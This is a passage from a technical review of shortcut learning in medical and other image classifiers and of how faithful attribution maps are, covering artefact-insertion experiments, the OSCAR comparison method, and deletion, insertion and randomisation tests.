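| Ruler | 2.2 | 1.2 | 22.0 | 19.9 |
| Red circle | 2.3 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 12.8 |

The frame pushed the scores towards "malignant". Of the 884 benign pictures, the number classified as malignant rose from 31 to 228, an increase equal to 22% of the benign pictures. Many other pictures' scores changed a lot without crossing the 0.5 threshold, as when a score rises from 0.10 to 0.42.

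This is strong evidence that the model was sensitive to that frame. The frame usually left the lesion uncovered, so missing medical information is unlikely to explain the change. The evidence for rulers is weak. On average they had no more effect than a red circle, which the model had never seen in training, so most of their influence could be a general reaction to unfamiliar objects. The circle was also an imperfect comparison because, as the researchers noted, it may resemble the dots and blobs that dermatologists look for in malignant lesions.

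### Did the training data cause the effect?

The direction of the frame's effect fits the manual counts, in which frames were five times as common in malignant pictures. But a large black border changes brightness and contrast far more than a small circle does, and a network might react to that change without having learned any link between frames and cancer. A border of the same size in a colour that never occurs in the dataset would have been a better comparison.

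Later results from Mikołajczyk and colleagues make a simple explanation less likely. They inserted five different frames into pictures from a larger dataset and tested another convolutional network, EfficientNet-B2, on them. On average, a frame changed 129 of 7,530 test predictions, or 1.7%, compared with 22% in the first experiment. Large frames usually turned benign predictions into malignant ones, but thin frames usually did the reverse. The effect therefore depends heavily on the frame and the model.

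The same study included an accidental test of the correlation. The researchers trained image generators on the ISIC pictures and added 15,000 generated malignant pictures to the training data. Frames appeared in 37% to 38% of the generated malignant pictures they checked, compared with 25% of the real ones, so the link between frames and malignancy became stronger. If this link determined the model's sensitivity, pictures from both generators should have increased it. With pictures from one generator, the average number of changed predictions rose from 129 to 223, but with pictures from the other it fell to 59. The strength of the correlation therefore cannot predict the sensitivity by itself. The correlation could still be a cause, because the added pictures also changed the size and balance of the training set.

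The effect of rulers is harder to explain. In the 2022 experiment, inserting rulers changed 81 predictions on average, 76 of them from malignant to benign. Those 76 were about 7.5% of the malignant pictures, too many to dismiss. But rulers were somewhat more common in malignant pictures, so a model that had learned this correlation should have shifted toward malignant when a ruler was added. One possible explanation is that the rulers, which the researchers copied from other photographs, hid part of the lesion.

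*A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations* (Jin and Ghassemi, 2025) used an image generator to add single artefacts to pictures from three datasets. Classifiers were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to the other artefacts tested. The weak effect of rulers found in 2020 therefore does not hold for every model and every way of inserting a ruler.

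A highlighted ruler in an attribution map would not prove that the model relied on it. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that a variant of Grad-CAM consistently marks a ruler in the corner of many pictures in HAM10000, another skin-lesion dataset. The paper attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. If so, a whole group of maps could highlight rulers even though the model hardly used the rulers.

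### The 2025 follow-up

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues repeated the insertion test on three types of network, using five frames and a set of rulers. They reported the share of predictions that changed and the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's images that a model identifies with how often its predictions of that class are correct.

| Network | Predictions changed by frames | F1 without and with frames | Predictions changed by rulers | F1 without and with rulers |
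|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 25.6% | 88.2% and 51.9% | 1.9% | 89.6% and 84.8% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 6.7% | 86.6% and 73.8% | 2.3% | 87.9% and 76.7% |
| Vision transformer | 66.6% | 88.9% and 32.2% | 2.5% | 88.9% and 87.5% |

At least 95% of the changes caused by frames were from benign to malignant, while most of those caused by rulers were from malignant to benign. The DenseNet121 result is close to the 22% from 2020. The vision transformer had the highest F1 score on unaltered pictures but was by far the most sensitive to frames, so ordinary test scores did not reveal this weakness. The researchers suspect that transformers are more vulnerable because they compare patches across the whole picture. But in a second task, which was to tell male from female faces, the transformer was the least affected of the three models when the researchers inserted glasses, which were nearly eight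 times as common on the men.

The main purpose of the 2025 paper was to reduce the bias. Removing artefacts from pictures is difficult and can leave new traces, so the researchers added artefacts instead. Their method, targeted data augmentation, inserts a random frame into each training picture with probability *p*, whatever its class. With *p* = 0.5, half of the pictures without a frame get one. Based on the manual counts, this raises the share with frames to about 53% for benign pictures and 63% for malignant ones. The ratio between the two shares falls from 5.0 to 1.2, so a frame becomes only weak evidence about the diagnosis.

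With the best of the four probabilities tested, frames changed 38 times fewer predictions for DenseNet121, 57 times fewer for the transformer and 2.7 times fewer for EfficientNet-B2. The test frames differed from the training frames, so the networks had not just memorised particular frames. For rulers, the improvement was smaller, about twofold for the two convolutional networks and fivefold for the transformer.

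The paper calls the increase in errors negligible, but that is true only of some settings. DenseNet121 performed almost as well as before on unaltered pictures. For EfficientNet-B2, the setting that worked best against frames lowered F1 on unaltered pictures from 86.6% to 83.2%, and inserting a frame every time lowered it to 73.0%. The transformer's F1 fell by about ten points with the setting that worked best against rulers.

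These results show that changing the training data can remove most of the sensitivity to frames, but they do not show what caused it. Random insertion weakens the correlation between frames and malignancy, but it also exposes the network to pasted frames. To separate these effects, researchers could train one network with frames pasted on 5% of the benign and 26% of the malignant pictures, and another with the same number of frames spread evenly over both classes. Because both networks would have the same exposure to frames, a difference in their sensitivity would come from the correlation.

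## Comparing a model's maps with those of reference models

Some shortcuts, unlike a black frame in skin photographs, have no visible sign. Clinicians generally cannot tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, so if an Alzheimer's classifier uses sex as a shortcut, they may not recognise this from its maps. But neural networks can often predict sex from such scans. An auditor can therefore compare the classifier's maps with those of a network trained to predict sex. If the classifier relies on sex, the high-scoring regions should match. Some match is likely even if it doesn't, because both networks will ignore the empty space around the head. The auditor also needs a third network, trained on balanced data, to show how much match to expect without the shortcut.

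### How OSCAR works

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* turned this idea into a method called OSCAR in December 2025. It compares three models:

- The audited model predicts the label, such as a diagnosis, and may have learned from biased data.
- The reference model predicts the same label, but its training data have roughly no link between the label and the attribute, such as sex.
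- The attribute model learns from the same images as the reference model but predicts the attribute.

The comparison has five steps.

1. Make an attribution map of every test image for each of the three models, explaining the class that the model predicts. The researchers mostly used Grad-CAM.
2. Divide all the maps into the same regions and average the scores within each region. The regions can be grid cells, patches that follow the edges in an average test image, or the areas of an anatomical atlas.
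3. Rank the regions within each image, with 1 for the highest average.
4. Take each region's median rank over all the images. The list of medians is the model's rank profile.
5. Compute the partial correlation between the audited model's profile and the attribute model's, which measures how far they agree beyond what the reference profile predicts.

For step 5, a straight line is fitted to predict the audited profile from the reference profile, and another to predict the attribute profile. What the lines fail to predict are the residuals e. The partial correlation is

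ρ = Σ eₐeₛ / √(Σ eₐ² · Σ eₛ²)

where *a* stands for the audited model, *s* for the attribute model, and the sums run over the regions.

Take a classifier that sorts faces into blond and not blond, with gender as the attribute and five regions.

| Region | Reference rank | Audited rank | Gender rank | Audited residual | Gender residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
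| Eyes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.28 |
| Mouth | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 4.00 |
| Shoulders | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

The line for the audited model is 0.9 + 0.7 × reference rank. It predicts a rank of 3 for the mouth, but the actual rank is 1, so the residual is −2. The products add up to 4.8, and the partial correlation is 4.8 / √(5.1 × 6.4) = 0.84.

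An ordinary correlation could mislead. Suppose another classifier ranks the regions in the order hair, eyes, shoulders, mouth, background. Its ordinary correlation with the gender model is 0.3, mainly because both rank the background last. Its partial correlation is −0.69, because the gender model ranks the mouth first, while this classifier ranks the mouth lower than the reference model does.

The products in the last column also show how much each region contributes to the agreement. They are OSCAR's region contribution scores, apart from scaling. Dividing them by the sum of their absolute values gives 75% for the mouth, 9% each for hair and background, 2% for shoulders and −5% for eyes. Hair has a positive score because both models rank it *lower* than the reference profile predicts, so a positive score does not always mean that the audited model uses that region.

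### Faces, chest X-rays and brain scans

The researchers introduced a strong link between label and attribute into three training sets. In the face data, for example, nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men. The test images were balanced.

| Task | Attribute | Exceptions to the link in training | Partial correlation, ResNet50 | Partial correlation, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
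| Blond or not (CelebA) | Gender | 50 of 10,000 images | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Fluid around the lungs (CheXpert) | Sex | 50 of 10,000 images | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Alzheimer's disease (ADNI) | Sex | 29 of 1,347 scans | 0.89 | Not tested |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the images, which made little difference.

To test whether the measure responds to shortcuts, which high values alone would not show, the researchers raised the share of exceptions in the face and X-ray training sets in steps to 40%, close to balance. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, becoming negative for faces and approaching zero for X-rays. For X-rays, the ordinary correlation between the audited and attribute models hardly changed, so detecting the effect required adjusting for the reference model. This experiment is the best evidence for OSCAR because it compares models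 whose training data differed mainly in the strength of the planted link.

When the link was strong, the contribution scores for faces were highest in the lower face, and they moved towards the hair as the data became more balanced. For X-rays, they were spread over much of the image. The researchers then used the scores to adjust the last feature layer of the trained models, weakening suspicious places and strengthening task-related ones. This raised the ResNet50 face model's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%, while moving the same weights to random places left that accuracy at 21% on average. The gain for the X-ray model was small, from 26% to 30%, and InceptionV3 got slightly worse on X-rays. The scores therefore located something that mattered to the face models, but the X-ray results give little support for the scores.

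### Encoding an attribute is not the same as using it

A common test for bias is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from a model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the model encodes the attribute but may not use it.

OSCAR's experiments included such a probe. For the ResNet50 X-ray models, it predicted sex with an AUROC of 92% when the training data had the strong link and 91% when they were balanced. For the face models, the figures were 98% and 97%. The probe would have flagged the biased and balanced models almost equally, although their worst-group accuracies and partial correlations were very different. The gap was larger for InceptionV3 on X-rays, at 88% against 76%, so what a model encodes does sometimes change with what it relies on.

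Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested whether chest X-ray models that encode age more strongly are also more unfair, meaning that their error rates vary more with the patient's age. They gave a model a second output that predicted age. During training, they could use this output to strengthen the age information inside the model, or reverse its influence to suppress that information. They trained and compared 125 versions with different settings.

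Brown and colleagues found that when the training data linked age with disease, models that encoded age more strongly tended to be less fair, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between encoding and unfairness. They found no significant relationship when the data was balanced. Among models that encoded age about equally well, the average disparity was 47% per decade of age for those trained on the biased data and 1.6% for those trained on the balanced data. They also examined a skin model that encoded age strongly and detected acne less reliably in older patients. Varying how strongly the model encoded age did not systematically change this unfairness, so an age shortcut was probably not the cause.

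Their test is closer to an experiment than OSCAR is, because it changes the suspected cause. But it requires training the model many times and does not show where in the image the evidence lies.

### Are the p-values valid?

OSCAR tests a partial correlation by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and counting how often a correlation at least as strong appears by chance. This assumes that the regions are interchangeable, but neighbouring regions in real maps usually have similar scores, and shuffling removes this smoothness. Two unrelated smooth maps will correlate strongly by chance much more often than two shuffled ones, so the test can produce p-values that are too small.

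Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare maps of the brain. *Spatial null models*, a collection of code for such comparisons, calls simple reshuffling a naive method that destroys a map's spatial structure. *Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology* adds that standard p-values depend on the rather arbitrary number of regions. The spin test, a popular remedy, projects the brain's surface onto a sphere and rotates the whole map, so that neighbours stay together. However, *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* (Bazinet, Liu and Misic, 2025) found that the projection distorts distances on the folded surface, and that false positives became more common as the maps became smoother.

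Grad-CAM makes the problem worse. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, its map has 7 × 7 cells for ResNet50 and 5 × 5 for InceptionV3. OSCAR enlarges the map and cuts it into as many as 256 blocks, but all of them come from only 49 or 25 numbers per image. The table gives the partial correlation needed for significance at the 5% level, calculated with the standard formula for independent values.

| Independent values | Partial correlation needed |
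|---|---|
| 256 | 0.12 |
| 49 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.67 |

The number of independent values may be well below 49, since neighbouring cells also resemble each other. Even with only ten, all the correlations from 0.76 to 0.97 would remain significant. The weaker correlations in partly balanced models are more doubtful, and a finer grid would not make them more reliable. Neither does OSCAR's second check, which repeatedly resamples the test images but keeps the same smooth maps.

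A better test would compare the real result with results from maps of the same smoothness. The auditor could generate these maps at random, or shift the whole map and wrap it around at the edges. Shifting a 7 × 7 map gives only 49 positions, so the smallest possible p-value with that method would be about 0.02.

Two profiles can also agree for a reason that has nothing to do with chance or shortcuts. Suppose all three models favour the centre of the picture, but each has so much variation of its own that any two profiles correlate at 0.5. The partial correlation between the audited and attribute models is then

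(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33

The reference profile is too noisy to remove all of the shared pattern. If every pair correlated at 0.9, the result would be 0.47.

An earlier version of the method had a more obvious fault of this kind. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) subtracted the reference ranks from both other profiles and correlated the differences. Three unrelated profiles with equal spread would give a correlation of 0.5, because both differences contain the same reference noise. Their six results on brain scans ranged from 0.08 to 0.85. The ordinary test found five significant, but a test that allowed for the shared reference found only three. One of those three was the 0.08, perhaps because it was unusually low for differences that share a reference.

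A simple safeguard is to train a second balanced model and substitute it for the audited one. Its partial correlation shows what the method reports when there should be little or no shortcut. OSCAR's nearly balanced models served roughly this purpose. Their results were near or below zero, which suggests that the shared pattern does not explain the high correlations.

### Grouping the images by shortcut

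In August 2026, Achara and colleagues computed the comparison separately for each image, so that shortcuts found in only some images would not be lost. Each image gets two sets of contribution scores. The shortcut scores show where the audited model agrees with the attribute model beyond the reference model, as before. The task scores show where it agrees with the reference model beyond the attribute model. The researchers keep the positive scores, combine both sets into one list per image and look for patterns that recur across the lists.

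Two methods were tried for finding patterns, k-means and non-negative matrix factorisation. K-means puts each image into one of a fixed number of groups, each represented by the average of its images' lists. Non-negative matrix factorisation describes each list as a weighted sum of a few patterns, with no negative weights, so an image can belong partly to several groups. The main experiments used eight groups. This method groups images by how three models' maps differ, whereas SpRAy clusters one model's maps.

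In the X-ray data, the shortcut scores were mostly outside the lungs, for example around the breast shadow. The lungs covered about 24% of the image but contained only 0.4% to 6.2% of the highest-scoring shortcut regions for the eight groups, and 10% for a single map of the whole dataset.

The researchers then tested whether the groups could help an auditor find the model's mistakes. They learned the groups and their error rates from half of the test images, then used them to rank the other half by risk. Inspecting a random 20% of images would find 20% of the errors on average. The table shows the share of errors in the riskiest 20%, using factorisation, for a vision transformer (ViT) and ResNet50. It also shows the results of a simpler ranking that uses no groups and puts the images with the lowest task alignment first. These are the images with the weakest partial correlation between the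 audited and reference models.

| Dataset and unwanted attribute | ViT, groups | ViT, low task alignment | ResNet50, groups | ResNet50, low task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, gender | 63.5% | 64.8% | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 57.1% | 60.8% | 40.2% | 43.0% |
| Birds, background | 48.1% | 46.2% | 73.8% | 79.5% |
| Tissue, hospital | 43.4% | 55.3% | 46.2% | 53.6% |
| Skin lesions, source of the picture | 40.2% | 44.2% | 31.5% | 34.5% |

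The groups did better than random inspection in every case, but the simpler ranking beat them in nine of the ten. Including the negative contribution scores as well gave the groups a small lead in nine cases. Ranking by similarity to the attribute model alone (shortcut alignment) found only 17% to 37% of the errors, no better than chance for tissue and skin lesions. Most of the useful information therefore came from how the audited model's map differed from the reference model's.

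The comparison left out an even simpler signal, which is whether the audited model and the reference model predict different classes for an image. The auditor already has the reference model and could inspect the images on which the predictions differ. Each map explains the class that its own model predicts, so low task alignment may partly reflect these differences. Until someone compares the two signals, it is unclear how much the maps add to finding errors.

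### Masking the suspected regions

If the shortcut scores mark regions that mislead the model, covering those regions should make the model fairer. Achara and colleagues divided each picture into 256 cells and covered 32 of them. They then measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups, where each group is a combination of label and attribute. The table gives this gap in percentage points for cells chosen from the group-level maps.

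| Dataset and model | No mask | Shortcut cells covered | Task cells covered | Random cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 27.6 | 28.8 | 69.8 | 38.5 |
| Faces, ViT | 23.7 | 28.1 | 74.4 | 32.5 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 41.4 | 35.5 | 46.8 | 35.7 |
| Chest X-rays, ViT | 36.9 | 29.6 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 24.2 | 25.9 | 83.0 | 59.3 |
| Birds, ViT | 41.6 | 42.5 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
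| Tissue, ResNet50 | 39.8 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 41.7 |
| Tissue, ViT | 31.6 | 39.5 | 43.4 | 35.9 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 25.0 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 40.2 |
| Skin lesions, ViT | 38.2 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 36.7 |

Covering task cells usually reduced performance a lot, so the task scores did mark evidence that the models needed. The result for shortcut cells is much weaker, since covering them narrowed the gap in only three of ten cases. Of these, only the transformer on X-rays is a clear success. Covering random cells worked about as well for ResNet50 on X-rays, and covering task cells worked about as well for the transformer on skin lesions.

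For tissue images, covering the shortcut grid cells widened the gap more than covering random ones did. A hospital's staining and scanner affect the whole image, so a mask over an eighth of it hides useful tissue while the model can still use the shortcut. The same is true of a forest or lake behind a bird. Covered cells are also unlike the images the model was trained on. With a finer grid, random masks sometimes did more harm than task masks.

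Changing the models' internal features worked better. Weakening shortcut regions while strengthening task regions narrowed the average gap in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. Weakening the shortcut regions alone had little or no reliable benefit for tissue and skin lesions, so the improvement there came mainly from strengthening the task regions.

### What the comparison requires

OSCAR requires the auditor to suspect a particular attribute and have labels for it. Unlike Global Saliency, it does not need an outline of the artefact, but it cannot discover that sex or the choice of hospital is the problem. The researchers suggest using other methods to propose candidate attributes and testing them one at a time. The attribute model must also be accurate enough to serve as a reference. For brain scans, it predicted sex with only 79% accuracy.

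Like other methods that aggregate by position, the original version needs images that line up. Cropped faces and chest X-rays roughly do, and the researchers aligned the brain scans with an atlas. The 2026 version compares the three models on the same image, so it can calculate the contribution scores without aligning different images. But the grouping step still compares these scores cell by cell, so, like SpRAy, it has difficulty with artefacts that change position from image to image.

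Even perfect alignment shows only that two models use the same place, not the same feature. For example, a sex classifier may use the breast shadow near the bottom of the chest, but fluid around the lungs also tends to collect there, so a diagnostic model could give this area high scores for a legitimate reason.

The reference model is often the hardest requirement to meet because it needs enough examples of every combination of label and attribute, and these are scarce when the dataset is strongly biased. The face data had only 1,374 training examples of blond men. The ResNet50 reference model for tissue still had an accuracy gap of 28 points, compared with 40 for the audited model, so agreement with it did not guarantee sound evidence. If balanced data produce a good reference model, a developer might use that model instead. OSCAR is more useful when balancing would mean throwing away many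 images, because it can help developers decide whether the bias is harmful enough to justify the loss.

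## Whether a map shows what the model uses

Averaging, clustering and comparison with reference models reveal what a model uses only if the maps are faithful, meaning that their scores reflect that use. Attribution methods often disagree, so they cannot all be faithful in the same sense. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

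Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility and localisation. A map is plausible if it looks right to a person, and it localises well if its high scores fall on the labelled object. If a model recognises horses by a watermark, a faithful map highlights the watermark, so it is implausible and localises badly. An auditor who chooses a method because it outlines horses neatly may therefore choose one that doesn't reveal the model's reliance on the watermark.

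*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives an example of this conflict. On a vision transformer, a new variant of relevance propagation, with settings chosen for localisation, placed 71% of its score inside the object's outline. AttnLRP, an existing variant for transformers, placed 64% there. But when the researchers removed pixels in order of score, the model's output fell faster with AttnLRP's scores.

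Localisation tests can also make maps look better than they are. The pointing game counts a success whenever the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used photographs in which a random pixel would succeed 59% of the time. Grad-CAM succeeded on essentially every image for three of the paper's eight networks, yet only 51% to 60% of its total score lay inside the object's exact outline.

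### Removing what the map marks

The most common tests of faithfulness hide regions in the order of their scores and record the model's output. Let *d* be the number of regions, Tᵢ the *i* highest-scoring ones, and p(S) the probability of the originally predicted class when only the regions in S are visible. With N for the set of all regions,

Deletion = (1/d) · Σᵢ p(N without Tᵢ)

Insertion = (1/d) · Σᵢ p(Tᵢ)

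where *i* runs from 1 to *d*. A faithful map should have a low deletion score, because removing the important regions first makes the probability fall early, and a high insertion score.

Suppose a picture has four regions, and a model relies mostly on one of them, a watermark. The model gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 for the full picture. Map A ranks the regions watermark, head, body, grass. Map B ranks them head, body, watermark, grass.

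| Regions removed | Probability, map A's order | Probability, map B's order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deletion score | 0.20 | 0.425 |

Adding the regions to an empty picture instead gives 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 for map A, an insertion score of 0.825. Map B gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, a score of 0.60. Map A does better on both tests, although most people would probably find map B more plausible.

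These tests assume that a picture with parts removed is still a fair input. As with LIME's grey patches, the probability may fall because evidence is missing or because the picture looks strange. The result also depends on what fills the removed parts. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a fixed filling, an average over replacements from other data, and replacements that fit the visible part of the picture. The last two agree only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. A realistic filling can also hide the effect of removing a part, because a good image generator would often replace a missing horse's head with another one, and the probability would hardly change.

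A random map can do better than some attribution methods in deletion tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared methods on the VGG16 network using selectivity, a deletion test in which lower scores are better. A random map scored 3.57, compared with 4.45 for DeepLIFT, 5.21 for occlusion (which covers one patch at a time) and 5.96 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. On ResNet18, a random map scored 4.07 and Grad-CAM 6.07. Random maps also beat Grad-CAM on ResNet18 in a second deletion test, which replaced pixels with the image's average colour, but DeepLIFT beat the random map in that test on VGG16.

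A likely reason is that a random map scatters the deleted pixels over the whole picture, which disrupts every edge and texture, while Grad-CAM removes one smooth patch. Deletion scores are therefore hard to compare between fine-grained and coarse maps. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score should cancel much of this advantage if both tests use the same filling. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) tested a small vision transformer on medical images, and random maps scored 0.376 on both tests, a difference of zero. Grad-CAM was only slightly better than chance by this measure, with a difference of 0.023. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the image, had a difference of 0.078.

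### Optimising the test directly

If insertion and deletion scores define a good map, a program can search for the map that maximises them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, October 2026) does this with a method named Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to rank the pixels of an image while the classifier stays fixed. Each training step draws a random number *k*, keeps the *k* highest-ranked pixels and hides the rest, then adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's probability for the original class. Because *k* varies, the second network learns a full ranking instead of one best set of pixels.

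On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, the average difference between insertion and deletion scores was 0.494 for Ra-NEM. It was 0.422 for RISE, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times, and 0.390 for Grad-CAM++. Ra-NEM had the best score on three classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. It took about 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE took 12.8 seconds. Ra-NEM would therefore suit an audit that needs many thousands of maps.

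The filling changed the scores but not the order of the three methods compared on one classifier:

| Filling | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Black | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

However, Ra-NEM's training used all three fillings, so these scores mainly show that the optimisation worked. The second network might have learned which scattered pixels keep the classifier confident in a damaged picture, and these may not be the pixels the classifier uses in an intact one. Ra-NEM again did best when Møller and colleagues measured how much of the picture had to be hidden to change the prediction, but this test also removes pixels. A test that does not remove them would be more convincing.

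A single ranking of regions also can't always show the best set of every size. Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking does so if these sets are nested, so that the best two regions include the best one. Suppose a watermark alone gives a probability of 0.6 and the head or the body alone gives 0.2, but the head and body together give 0.9, more than any other pair. The best single region is then the watermark, but the best pair is the head and body. Møller and colleagues call the nesting assumption arguably unrealistic for many real models, but point out that anyone who presents a single map makes it implicitly.

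### Retraining, predicted changes and known features

Remove-and-retrain avoids unfamiliar inputs by making them familiar. The tester hides the highest-scoring *t* percent of pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the result, and computes

Drop(t) = accuracy of the original network − accuracy of the retrained network

In remove-and-retrain, a large drop in accuracy counts in the map's favour. But the test measures whether the marked pixels carried information missing from the rest of the picture, not whether the original network used them. If a network recognises horses by a watermark, a perfect map marks the watermark. Once the watermark is removed, the new network can learn to recognise the horses themselves, so accuracy barely drops and the perfect map scores poorly. The new network may also learn from the shape of the hidden area. The test is therefore a poor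 way to judge maps meant to reveal shortcuts.

Infidelity tests the size of the scores as well as their order. For a change *I* subtracted from the image *x*, the map *g* predicts that the output *f* will fall by Σᵢ Iᵢg(i). Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction over many changes:

Infidelity = average of (Σᵢ Iᵢg(i) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

The result depends on which changes the tester includes. In the two-cue network used earlier to explain DeepLIFT, either the horse or the watermark is enough for an output of 1. DeepLIFT gives each cue 0.5, and the gradient gives each 0. If the tester removes only one cue at a time, the output never changes, so the infidelity is 0 for the gradient and 0.25 for DeepLIFT. If the tester also tries removing both cues together, and all three changes are equally likely, the gradient's infidelity rises to 0.33 and DeepLIFT's falls to 0.17. As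 in the LIME example, only removing both cues shows that the model depends on them. Infidelity also assumes that the changed images are fair inputs.

Another option is to build images for which the relevant features are known. If A is the set of pixels that determine the right answer, the score is

Share = Σ |g(p)| over the pixels in A / Σ |g(p)| over all pixels

Nishankar and colleagues list two synthetic datasets for this purpose: CLEVR-XAI, which asks questions about computer-generated scenes, and FunnyBirds, which shows artificial birds assembled from parts. A program can redraw a bird without its beak, which avoids leaving a hole in the image. This test assumes that the model uses the features that define the answer. High accuracy makes this more likely, but the model could still be using another feature in the images that also predicts the answer.

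### Scores on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on 1,000 photographs, using one convolutional network (ResNet-50) and seven networks from the vision transformer family. They measured faithfulness in two ways. For faithfulness correlation, they hid random sets of pixels and correlated each set's total attribution score with the change in the network's output. For faithfulness estimate, they hid the pixels in steps, in order of their scores, and correlated the scores with the changes in output. On both measures, 1 is the best possible result and 0 means no relationship.

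| Network | Correlation, Grad-CAM | Correlation, LIME | Estimate, Grad-CAM | Estimate, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.229 | 0.015 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.001 | −0.014 | 0.013 | −0.051 |
| Swin-B | 0.033 | −0.001 | 0.052 | −0.248 |
| PVT-v2 | −0.045 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.255 |
| MaxViT-S | −0.054 | 0.014 | −0.093 | −0.162 |
| MobileViT-v2 | −0.001 | 0.012 | −0.005 | 0.037 |
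| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.042 | −0.011 | 0.149 | 0.097 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.041 | −0.038 | 0.114 | 0.038 |

The first measure could not distinguish the methods. All its averages lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and no method was consistently better than the others across the networks (P = 0.57). The test settings may explain this. Each random set contained 224 of the 50,176 pixels, or 0.4% of the picture, and hiding so little seldom changes a prediction much. The researchers also used only 20 sets per image. A correlation computed from 20 unrelated pairs of numbers typically differs from zero by about 0.23, and the results for individual images varied by about that much.

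On the second measure, Grad-CAM scored higher than LIME on seven of the eight networks. It did best on ResNet-50 but did not repeat that result on most of the transformers. Differences among all the methods were not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.055). The comparison may also have been unfair to LIME. Nishankar and colleagues replaced all scores with their absolute values, so a patch that lowered the class score counted as evidence for the class. Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so this step did not change them.

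These results mean that doing well on ResNet-50 is weak evidence that a method will do well on a different type of network, though they do not establish that the maps are unfaithful. The warning about other networks also applies to the benchmark's stability results. DeepLIFT was not among the 13 methods, and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16, where it scored −0.009 and −0.025.

### Randomising the model

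Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that changes the model but keeps the image the same. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so if replacing them with random numbers doesn't change a map, the map can't explain what the network learned. They randomised all the weights at once, one layer at a time, or in a cascade from the output down. They also trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

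According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only plain gradients and Grad-CAM fully passed the tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. For most methods, the maps of a handwritten zero looked much the same whether the network had learned from real or shuffled labels. The failures changed how researchers regarded attribution maps, but later work questioned what the tests measure.

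Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the test's result depends on the task. If a picture has one object on a plain background, a map from a random network may follow the object's edges and so resemble a good map. They built pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. On these tasks, the test gave no reason to prefer one method to the other. Guided backpropagation could still be insensitive to the last layer, which makes the final decision, because the two networks also differed in their lower layers and its maps could reflect only those differences.

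Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised the cascade in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Randomising the upper layers leaves the activations below them intact, and channels with large activations tend to contribute strongly to the output even through random weights. A faithful map should therefore change only in part, while a meaningless map of independent random pixels changes completely and gets an excellent score. The test can detect a method that does not respond to the weights, but a larger change in the map does not show that a method is better.

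Hedström and colleagues later proposed two changes to the test. One averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image before making the comparison, which reduces the effect of noise in the maps. The other replaces the comparison with a check of whether the map becomes more disordered once the model is fully randomised.

The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists three measures from the original study: rank correlation, the structural similarity index, and the correlation between summaries of the edges in the two maps. These sometimes disagreed with each other and with how the maps looked. In July 2026, Angelakis randomised the weights of small vision transformers and compared the maps of 28 images before and after. The "built-in" map in the table is part of the model's own calculation.

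| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
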